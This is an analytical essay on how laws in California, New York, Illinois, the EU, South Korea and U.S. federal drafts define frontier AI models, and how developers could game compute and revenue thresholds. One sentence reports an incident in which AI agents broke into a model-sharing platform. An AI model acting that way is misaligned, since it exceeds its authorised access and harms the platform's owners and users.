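# Defining frontier AI models in law by genus and differentia, and whether such definitions resist threshold gaming

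## What a legal definition of a frontier model is made of

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, and can write, program and reason about almost any subject. Since 2023, several governments have put duties on the companies that build these models, mainly to test them for dangerous abilities, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The word "frontier" has no settled meaning, so each law has to define the models it covers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the term "dual-use foundation model". The European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and California's 2025 statute, SB 53, uses "frontier model". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that if the boundary is unclear, some companies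 will pay to follow rules that don't apply to them, others will break rules without knowing it, and the public will pay for the litigation.

Most legal definitions of a frontier model name a general kind of thing, the genus, and add a feature, the differentia, that distinguishes the regulated members of that kind. Instead of complying, a company can build or describe its product so that it falls just outside the definition. Whether the definition resists this "threshold gaming" depends a good deal on which genus and differentia the drafter chose.

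### Genus and differentia

Hitchcock's handbook *Definition* defines a clock as a time-keeping device (genus) that its maker did not design to be worn or carried on the person (differentia). Each part is necessary, so a pocket watch is not a clock. Together they are sufficient, so anything that has both features is a clock. The definer has some freedom over the genus, but "free-standing device" would be a poor choice because it leaves out watches, which readers need to tell apart from clocks. As a differentia, "has moving parts" is too narrow because it excludes digital clocks, and "not worn on the body" is too broad because it includes pocket watches. In regulation, these faults are called under-inclusion (missing things the law's purpose requires it to cover) and over-inclusion (covering things the purpose does not require).

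California's definition works the same way. SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, applies the term "frontier model" to any foundation model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. "Foundation model" is the genus and the compute threshold is the differentia. The law also defines "foundation model" by genus and differentia, as an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed to produce general outputs, and adaptable to many different tasks. It then uses "frontier model" to define developers. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

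Every condition in such a definition is necessary, so a developer can avoid coverage by failing any one of them. It can stay at or below 10^26 operations, or argue that its model is not general by design, regardless of how many operations it used. When a legislature adds a condition to spare small firms, such as the revenue floor, it also gives developers another way to avoid the duties that depend on that condition.

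### From known cases to a general rule

Drafters base a legal definition of a frontier model on known examples. A drafter in 2023 had a handful, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, and had to decide which of their features to keep. This step, called abstraction, means leaving out what is particular to each model, such as its maker, its product name and whether it accepts images, and keeping what the models share and other software lacks.

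Drafters must judge how much to leave out of a definition. Executive Order 14110 required "at least tens of billions of parameters" (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a model that "generally uses self-supervision", meaning that it learns from raw data without human labels. Both were true of the big models of the day. California left both out, which makes its definition harder to game, because a developer can't avoid it merely by fitting the same ability into fewer parameters.

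Hitchcock advises definers to collect varied examples of what a term should cover and of similar things it should not. The American threshold of 10^26 operations had no existing examples of the first kind. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the most capable models of 2024 at 5×10^25 operations or fewer, and Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, knew of no model above 10^26 at the end of 2024. (About twenty appeared to exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25.) The American number was a guess at where unfamiliar territory would begin. Hitchcock concludes that definitions of terms that apply to nothing, such as "unicorn", can be tested only against imagined cases. The drafter of a forward-looking threshold is in much the same position, and has to imagine future models, including those whose developers know the statute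 and may design around it.

A definition made by abstraction may also include a feature that is common but not essential. Practically all clocks in 1900 had moving parts, so someone surveying them might well have included moving parts in the definition, though they have little to do with what a clock is for. Similarly, the leading models of 2023 were all trained with an enormous amount of computation. Much of the dispute over these laws is about whether that much computation is essential to such models or is only how people happened to build them at the time.

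### What a definition does inside a statute

A statute stipulates what a word means, whereas a dictionary reports how people use it and can get the usage wrong. *Definitions in law* (Macagno, 2010) gives the example of burglary, which requires an "entry". In the legal sense, a bullet shot into a room is an entry. When the statutory meaning conflicts with the everyday one, the statutory meaning applies. So a model trained with 9×10^25 operations is not a frontier model under SB 53, even if engineers would call it one. A critic can only argue that the legislature put the threshold in a bad place.

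A definition's scope also depends on its verb. Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions*, a guide for people who draft federal legislation, distinguishes "means", which makes a definition exhaustive, from "includes", which adds to a term's ordinary meaning. The guide warns against adding as much as Canada's Criminal Code does, where "cattle" include horses, pigs and goats. SB 53 uses "means" to define a frontier model, so a regulator cannot bring in a model below the threshold because it resembles those above it. The next sentence uses the looser verb in its rule for counting compute, where the total "shall include" fine-tuning and certain other work done after the original training run.

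A legislature could instead list the regulated models by name. Macagno objects that definitions by list supply no criterion for unforeseen cases, which in AI means models released after the list is written.

When a term is fundamental to a statute, the Department of Justice Canada guide treats its definition as equivalent to an application provision, a clause that fixes what the statute applies to, and suggests moving it to the front of the text. "Frontier model" is such a term. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident involving a frontier model to the state within 15 days of discovering it, but the law only encourages a report if the incident involves a foundation model below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Two models with the same abilities, one at 0.9×10^26 operations and the other at 1.1×10^26, can do the same damage, but their developer has to report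 only the incident involving the second. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents broke into a platform for sharing models, outside regulation.

The definition also affects who must prove what. In another of Macagno's examples, Tennessee defines murder as "the knowing killing of another", and the law presumes manslaughter if the prosecutor cannot prove "knowing". By the same logic, a state that accuses a developer of ignoring its duties would have to prove the operation count, even though the developer holds the records.

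### Training compute and what it stands for

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular architecture. Training runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Multiplying two decimal numbers is one FLOP.

The count is the total number of operations, not the number per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9×10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^26 operations would occupy about 10,000 chips for a year, though real training runs do not sustain the full rate. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing would cost about $70 million, excluding staff and assuming a rental price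 they admit is optimistic. *Legal Considerations* put the cost above $100 million.

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model acquires broad abilities from a vast and general body of data, mostly by predicting the next piece of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, selected dataset to sharpen or steer those abilities. Both stages use the same arithmetic, as Pistillo and Villalobos point out, but they differ in the amount of training, the kind of data and the effect. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Distillation means training a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Inference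 means running a finished model to get answers. It also uses compute, and up to a point a developer can use more compute for inference to make up for using less in training, but neither Executive Order 14110 nor the AI Act counts inference compute towards its threshold.

Legislators care about harm, but nobody can measure the harm a model will do before it exists, so compute serves as a proxy. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (roughly, its error in predicting text), a regularity researchers call a scaling law. Lower loss tends to come with greater capability, which gives more scope for misuse and makes the model's failures more serious. These relationships are all loose. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and want it used only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

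The scaling laws they rely on describe pre-training, and they advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the change roughly coincides with the shift to reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The timing does not prove that this shift caused the acceleration, but it makes pre-training compute alone look like a poor guide to what a finished model can do.

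### Three ways to end up outside

A developer can relabel a model without changing it. Suppose a company uses 2×10^26 operations to train a model on text of every kind, sells it as a "software engineering engine", and maintains that it never designed the model for generality of output. The dispute is then only about whether the model falls within the genus. The remedy is to define the genus by what went into the model or what it can do, which an outsider can examine, and to give little weight to the developer's stated intent.

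Redesign changes how a developer makes a model so that the operation count falls while capability stays much the same. Pistillo and Villalobos imagine a developer that has a model below the threshold and wants a stronger one. Training the new model from scratch would exceed the threshold. Heavy fine-tuning of the old model might achieve similar capability without exceeding it, and Executive Order 14110 did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. A better genus does not solve this problem. The law needs either a counting rule that includes the missing operations, as California's does for fine-tuning, or an anti-avoidance clause that treats an equivalent model as covered.

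A compute threshold can become obsolete without anyone thinking about the law, because training methods improve and a given capability takes fewer operations each year. In December 2026 McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, some considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. IT之家 reports that he attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training. If so, the low totals do not come from leaving out the later stages that California counts.

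Heim and Koessler expected efficiency gains and classed them as natural progress, not circumvention. That seems right, so a clause aimed at arrangements made to escape the law will not cover them. Addressing them requires changing the threshold or adding another feature to the definition. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25, although it expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most other developers.

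Only relabelling and redesign are gaming. But outsiders can find it hard to tell redesign from obsolescence, because developers have strong commercial reasons to save compute whether or not a statute counts it. One company may use distillation to evade the statute and another to save money, and both may produce the same model. Remedies that depend on proving a motive will therefore often fail.

### Four tests for a draft

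Four questions are enough to compare one draft definition with another.

1. Does the definition match the law's purpose? The findings in SB 53 speak of tracking the frontier and warning of serious risks from the most advanced systems, without burdening smaller companies behind it. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes the targets as developers of "the most powerful and expensive models". In 2025 it was natural to treat those as one group. A model that is powerful and comparatively cheap to train belongs to only half of the phrase.

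2. Can a developer know its status before training? Companies plan large runs with care and can estimate the operations from the architecture and the amount of data. What the model will be able to do they mostly learn afterwards, which is a standing difficulty for definitions that rest on capability. A compute count has some of the same trouble once later fine-tuning goes into the total, since a model can then cross the line months after its first run.

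3. Can an outsider check it? A company that rents out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design. But AI developers usually keep their totals secret for competitive reasons, and by McCandlish's account outsiders had generally overestimated what Claude models took to train. A regulator with no right to see the records would probably have made the same error.

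4. What capability must a developer give up to escape? Heim and Koessler consider compute hard to circumvent because, with the architecture and training algorithm held fixed, less compute means a less capable model. A developer that slips under the line then pays for it with a weaker product, and the law may have lost little. Take away the fixed algorithm and the argument goes too: whoever can reach the frontier with 8×10^25 operations gives up nothing to stay under 10^26. SB 53 instructs California's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions, to consider early determination, simplicity and outside verification. Difficulty of escape is not on the list.

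## The definitions in force and proposed, taken apart

By December 2026, three American states, the European Union and South Korea had enacted laws that single out the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025, but before it applied to anyone, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced the original article with one that follows California's definitions almost word for word. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) dates the signing to March 27, 2026, and the new text takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Large developers must register with Illinois from January 2027 but need not publish a safety framework or hire an outside auditor until January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' client note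 *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 22, 2026, together with a presidential decree that sets its numerical thresholds.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a federal law, the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that supplies legislative text for one part of that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Since June, Anthropic has urged legislators to cover large developers' models starting at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

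The table breaks each text into its parts. "And" means that a model must meet every condition, and "or" means that one is enough.

| Text and status | Genus | Differentia | Joined by | Legal effect | Who bears the duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Foundation model | More than 10^26 operations in training | And | Fixed line | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue |
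| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Foundation model | More than 10^26 operations, and some link to New York | And | Fixed line | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million |
| Illinois SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | Foundation model | More than 10^26 operations | And | Fixed line | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million, including a yearly audit |
| EU AI Act, in force | General-purpose AI model | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | Or | Rebuttable presumption, plus designation | Providers of any size |
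| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree, in force | AI system | At least 10^26 operations, and conditions on how advanced and risky the system is | And | Fixed minimum with further conditions | AI business operators |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Foundation model | More than 10^26 operations | And | Fixed line | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million |
| FRONTIER Act, bill in committee | Foundation model in interstate or foreign commerce | More than 10^26 operations | And | Fixed line | Frontier developers, with two higher tiers set by revenue and AI spending |
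| Anthropic's proposal, no legal force | AI model | 10^25 operations | And | Fixed line | Large developers |

### The ladder in SB 53

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) builds up its definitions in four steps, and each step uses the one below it.

1. A foundation model, the genus, is broadly trained, general by design and adaptable. Nobody owes the state anything merely for building one.
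2. A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train.
3. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or has started to. It must publish a short transparency report when it releases one, giving such things as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.
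4. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks it finds in its own internal use of its models.

A flaw in a lower definition carries over to every definition above it. Suppose a company with $50 billion in revenue trains a model with 3×10^26 operations and persuades a court that it designed the model only to write software. The model is then not a foundation model, so it is not a frontier model. If the company has no other model of that size, it is not a frontier developer, and so it cannot be a large one, whatever its revenue. Falling outside a higher definition does not affect the lower ones. A company that has raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing fails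 the revenue test, but it is still a frontier developer if it has trained a frontier model.

That company's duties are weaker than they look, though, because SB 53's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. New York's main penalty section has the same limit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, describes SB 53 as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue. This misreads the definitions but roughly describes whom the attorney general can fine.

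The compute threshold also enters the definitions of harm. A "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 is a risk that a frontier developer's handling of a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If a model trained with 9×10^25 operations helped someone make a nerve agent that killed a thousand people, the risk that led to those deaths would not be a catastrophic risk under the statute. In one of its findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

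Only the whistleblower chapter returns to the wider genus, redefining "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model". The chapter therefore protects a safety employee at a frontier developer who reports a danger from one of the company's smaller models, but not an employee who does the same job at a company that has never started a run above 10^26, however dangerous the model.

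SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so no such model exists on the first day of a training run. The law covers developers at that stage by including any person who "intends to use" that much compute. A company that plans a run of 2×10^26 is therefore a frontier developer from the day it begins. A company that plans 9×10^25 becomes one only if it later decides to add enough training to pass the threshold. Planning in instalments can therefore only postpone the duties, because the later training counts toward the total.

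The revenue test also has a lag. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2027. Because "was trained" has no time limit, a model above the threshold remains a frontier model long after better ones have replaced it.

SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. The California Department of Technology, which conducts the review, lists three definitions as covered: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The list omits "foundation model", although the other three definitions depend on it. A separate clause tells courts to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes. This might help the state argue that a coding model with broad abilities is a foundation model. It would not bring a model trained with 9.9×10^25 operations under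 the act, because the definition of a frontier model requires more than 10^26.

### Small differences in New York and Illinois

The three state laws word their thresholds differently, in ways that could matter to a developer close to a threshold and trying to avoid coverage. Latham & Watkins call the thresholds "materially identical", which is true for a company well above or well below them.

New York and Illinois both define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Two companies that agreed to divide a training run so that neither performed more than 10^26 operations could therefore count as one developer. California's chapter does not define "person", so a prosecutor there would have to find a basis elsewhere in the law for treating the two companies as one.

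Illinois leaves out California's words about intention. It defines a frontier developer as someone who "trains, or initiates the training of," a frontier model using the specified compute. A company halfway through its first very large run has initiated training, but it does not yet have a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A court would probably include the company anyway, since "initiates" would otherwise add nothing to "trains." The present tense also makes it less clear whether Illinois covers a company that trained one frontier model in 2026 and has trained none since. That company plainly fits the wording in California and New York, which is "has trained."

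New York's act applies only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. It exempts a research consortium called Empire AI, and also accredited New York colleges to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI. A company can't claim the college exemption directly, but if a company and a college trained a model together, people would dispute whose model it was.

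The verb "trained" also leaves some companies outside the definition without any effort on their part. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) tells clients that companies that only use, host or license other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. New York has no clause exempting these companies; they are excluded because they have not trained a model.

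Both states also forbid a large frontier developer to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and New York will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list should make it easier to see which developers regard themselves as outside the definition. But the penalty provision for failing to file refers to a person who operates a "large frontier model", a term that Senate Bill 8828 never defines. The drafters evidently meant a large frontier developer's frontier model, but someone reading the provision literally could argue about what makes a model large.

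### The EU's presumption

The EU AI Act starts from the "general-purpose AI model", which Article 3(63) defines as a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition applies however the provider puts the model on the market, but excludes models in research or prototyping before release.

The genus "general-purpose AI model" is harder to relabel than California's "foundation model" because a general-purpose model has to "display" generality, which a regulator can test by giving it a variety of tasks. A foundation model has to be "designed" for generality, which makes evidence of the company's intent relevant. The European Commission has also published guidelines that, Rijo reports, treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text,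 images or video.

Three more provisions set out the differentia. Under Article 3(64), a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it is at least as capable as the leading general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to those capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on such things as health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

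Training compute serves only as evidence of high-impact capabilities. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Article 52 allows the provider to argue, with the notification, that its model exceptionally does not present systemic risks because of its particular characteristics. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a comparison of these laws by the think tank Center for Data Innovation, summarizes this argument as showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. That fits the definitions, because a model without high-impact capabilities cannot pose a risk specific to them. The provider must persuade the Commission, or the model stays in the category.

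In California, crossing 10^26 is both necessary and sufficient for a foundation model to be a frontier model. In the EU, crossing 10^25 creates a presumption that the provider can rebut. Crossing it is not necessary for classification, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Under the wording of Article 51, a model below the threshold that matches the most advanced models meets the first condition even without designation, though in practice someone would have to establish that it matches them.

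For designation, Annex XIII of the act lists what the Commission should consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the compute used in training, which the Commission may infer from cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
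- the model's reach in the EU market, which the act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access;
- the number of registered end users.

No single item on the list is decisive, so a developer that has optimized its model to score low on one can still have the model designated because of the others. This also makes the outcome less predictable. A company that trains a model with 8×10^24 operations can be certain that the presumption does not apply, but not that the Commission won't designate the model anyway. A company whose model is designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

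A developer still gains something by stopping just short of 10^25. It no longer has to prove anything, and the Commission must notice the model, gather evidence and reach a decision while the model may already be in use.

California considered a step in this direction but abandoned it. CSIS quotes an earlier version of SB 53 that would have required the attorney general to send the legislature a proposal after finding that less well-resourced developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. Adding those developers to the definition would still have required a new statute. Nobody in California can now bring an individual model under the act by decision.

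### South Korea's minimum

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act places safety duties on businesses whose AI systems reach a level of cumulative training compute set by presidential decree. Those businesses must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents. The decree puts the level at 10^26 operations and adds conditions about how advanced the system's technology is and how serious its risks are.

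In South Korea, reaching 10^26 is necessary but not sufficient. The genus, "AI system", has no generality requirement, so a company cannot escape the definition by claiming that its model is specialized, as it can in California. But the extra conditions allow a developer above the threshold to argue that its system is no longer state of the art, or that its risks are not grave enough. A developer below the threshold falls outside the definition without having to argue anything. The EU also combines compute with judgment, but there judgment can be used to include a model below the threshold, whereas in South Korea it can only be used to exclude a system above it.

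### The federal drafts and Anthropic's proposal

The Great American AI Act draft keeps the states' compute threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the draft with the state laws, points out that the draft also requires even an ordinary frontier developer to have more than $50 million in gross revenue. A research company that has trained a frontier model but has almost no revenue would have some duties in California and none under the draft. The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the three state frontier laws to be among those most affected.

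The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) moves the $50 million revenue condition from frontier developers to large frontier developers. To count as large, a developer and its affiliates must together have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. A "very large frontier developer" must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The bill requires these figures to be tested again each month, so a fast-growing company could move into a higher tier during the year, whereas in California it must wait for the new year.

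A spending test looks like the obvious way to catch a rich laboratory with no customers. But the bill joins spending to revenue with "both", so it doesn't. Consider three companies that have each trained a frontier model:

- A laboratory with $20 million in revenue and $4 billion in AI spending over three years is not large under the state laws or the FRONTIER Act.
- A company with $100 million in revenue each year and $3 billion in AI spending over three years is large under the FRONTIER Act but not in the states.
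- A company with $2 billion in revenue each year and only $600 million in AI spending over three years is large in the states but not under the FRONTIER Act.

The bill would cover all three if it used "or" instead of "both". It counts spending on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, whether the company records it as a current expense or a long-term investment, so a company could not lower the figure by changing its bookkeeping.

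The bill numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 but refers to them by letter, so "frontier developer" depends on the compute specification in a "subsection (l)" that does not exist. The intention is clear enough, since L is the twelfth letter and "frontier model" is the twelfth definition. The reference should still be corrected before enactment because the bill's entire scope depends on it.

Anthropic's proposal keeps a test of developer size and lowers the compute threshold to 10^25, the same as the EU's. The EU, however, applies its presumption to providers of any size. Under Anthropic's proposal, the lower threshold would cover more models and the size test would still exclude small companies, but the law would miss a small company that trains a very capable model cheaply.

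### One model under every text

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a general-purpose model using 5×10^25 operations, and has never trained or begun to train a larger one.

The model has used half the compute that California, New York and Illinois require for a frontier model. The company is therefore not a frontier developer in those states, regardless of its $2 billion, and does not have to publish a transparency report or report incidents. California and Illinois encourage reports about models below the threshold, but only from frontier developers. South Korea's safety duties for high-compute systems do not apply either, because the model is below the decree's minimum. The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act would also exclude the model because it has used too little compute.

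The model's count of 5×10^25 is five times the EU threshold. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks and, unless it rebuts the presumption, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Its revenue does not affect the classification. Its chance of rebutting the presumption depends on what else is on the market. It may succeed if the model is inefficient and rivals have long overtaken it. But according to McCandlish, some Claude models below 10^26 advanced the frontier in 2026, so a count of 5×10^25 would not by itself suggest that the model is second-rate.

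Anthropic's proposal would probably cover the model too, because its training compute is well above 10^25 operations and the company is large by the states' measure. The example is not unusual. Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations in May 2026, and three above 10^26.

If the company continues with reinforcement learning that takes another 6×10^25 operations, the total reaches 1.1×10^26, and all three states' definitions cover the model. If the company also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a large frontier developer. In South Korea the model now passes the compute minimum, so coverage depends on the decree's other conditions. Under the FRONTIER Act the company would be a frontier developer, but a large one only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. Its $6 billion in revenue over that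 period would meet the revenue requirement for the "very large" tier, but that tier also requires $10 billion in AI spending.

If the company instead finds a way to get the original model's abilities from 9×10^24 operations, the EU presumption does not apply to the new model, and Anthropic's proposal does not cover it. The Commission could still designate the new model if it found out how capable the model was.

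## Whether to regulate the model, the system or the company

A drafter has to choose the genus before setting a threshold, because the genus determines what the threshold measures. "More than 10^26 operations" is a fairly definite test for a model. It is less definite for a product that combines several models and means little for a company, whose computers run all year on many kinds of work. The American states and the EU start from the model, while South Korea starts from the AI system. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law should start from the company.

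### How general a model has to be

An outsider with access to a model can check two of SB 53's conditions for a foundation model, broad training data and adaptability to many tasks. A third condition, that the model be designed for generality, depends on the developer's purpose. California's earlier frontier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, did not include this condition. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* records, it applied to any "artificial intelligence model" above its thresholds, general or not. Executive Order 14110 did require generality, but its phrase "applicable across a wide range of contexts" describes the model rather than the developer's plans for it.

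A genus limited to general models also leaves out models that really are specialized. The executive order's interim test had a separate threshold of only 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act has a similar provision, so the developer of a powerful model for designing viruses may fall outside both laws without relabelling the model.

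The AI Act's test is whether a model "displays significant generality", but the Act has no measure of how much generality is significant. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) conclude that a precise list of capabilities is not feasible. They instead give an indicative criterion of more than 10^23 operations in training and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. According to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which compares the final version with the draft, the Commission first proposed 10^22 operations and a rebuttable presumption. That presumption would have had a stronger legal effect than the indicative criterion.

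The threshold of 10^23 operations comes from a recital in the AI Act that associates generality with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of data. For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the word-sized pieces of text used in training). In one of the European Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5×10^22 operations, which is below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, and at 1.3×10^23 operations it is above. Compute is therefore a rough guide to generality, but the imprecision hardly matters near the frontier. A model trained with 10^26 operations is at a thousand times the threshold, so any dispute will be about what it can do.

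### A general model sold as a narrow one

Selling a general model as a "software engineering engine" should not take it outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission counts code as text, so the engine meets its indicative criterion for a general-purpose model. The provider could still argue that the engine is an exception, since the Commission's guidelines describe several, such as models trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images or produce songs. But each is an exception only if it can do nothing else competently. An engine that can also draft a contract and explain a chemical synthesis would not qualify, because the AI Act's definition applies however the provider markets the model.

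In California, the company could produce design documents that mention only software. The state would point to the breadth of the training data and the model's abilities, and a court would probably infer the design from what the company built. But the state would not need to win that argument if the statute used "capable of" instead of "designed for".

A more careful developer might train its general model to refuse everything except programming questions. The executive order's definition covered a similar case, since it applied to a model even if users received it with safeguards against its dangerous abilities. The Commission likewise won't accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk class. SB 53 has no such provision, though the adaptability condition helps a little because further training can often remove a refusal.

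### Several models presented as separate items

A developer could train eight models with 2×10^25 operations each, including one to plan, one to write code and one to check the results, and sell them as a single assistant. Training them would take 1.6×10^26 operations in total, but no single model would take more than 10^26, so on the natural reading of SB 53 there would be no frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that dozens or hundreds of small models running in parallel are safer than one large model merely because each took less compute to train.

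The state's one argument from the text is that the whole assistant is a single model, which would put its total above the threshold. SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and the whole assistant fits that description. But the counting rule refers to "the original training run" and to later changes to "a preceding foundation model". Those phrases suit a single set of weights with a single history, so a court would more likely side with the developer.

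When a developer merges the weights of several models into one, the European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to build all of them. Merging three models of 4×10^24 operations therefore produces a model of 1.2×10^25, which is above the EU threshold. The guidelines don't call for adding the compute together if the developer keeps the models separate and has them exchange messages. The Commission could try to designate the models individually, but perhaps none of the three is especially capable alone. Its best argument may be that Annex XIII lists the tools a model can use, and that each model uses the other two as tools.

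South Korea's law is better placed, because its genus is the AI system and its test is cumulative compute. A regulator there could plausibly treat the assistant as one system and add up the compute used to train its parts. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, points out that products such as OpenAI Codex and OpenClaw are agentic systems built around models, and that rules for models don't cover them. Rules for systems would, but they would also cover every small company's application that runs on somebody else's frontier model, unless the law limits its duties to whoever did the training. A developer can also redraw a system's boundaries by selling eight assistants that call one another. To prevent this, a drafter could base an anti-avoidance clause on the rules in platform law against splitting a service in this way. Splitting the training itself between companies is a problem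 for the counting rule.

### When two versions are one model

Developers often make a new release by training an old model further. The European Commission treats the result as the same model. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with a large pre-training run and includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release. Only another large pre-training run starts a new model, whatever name or version number the provider uses.

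Compute used for updates counts toward the threshold along with compute used for pre-training. A provider that pre-trains a model with 8×10^24 operations and then adds two updates of 1.5×10^24 each has therefore reached 1.1×10^25. The provider must also keep its documentation current and continue assessing risks throughout the model's life.

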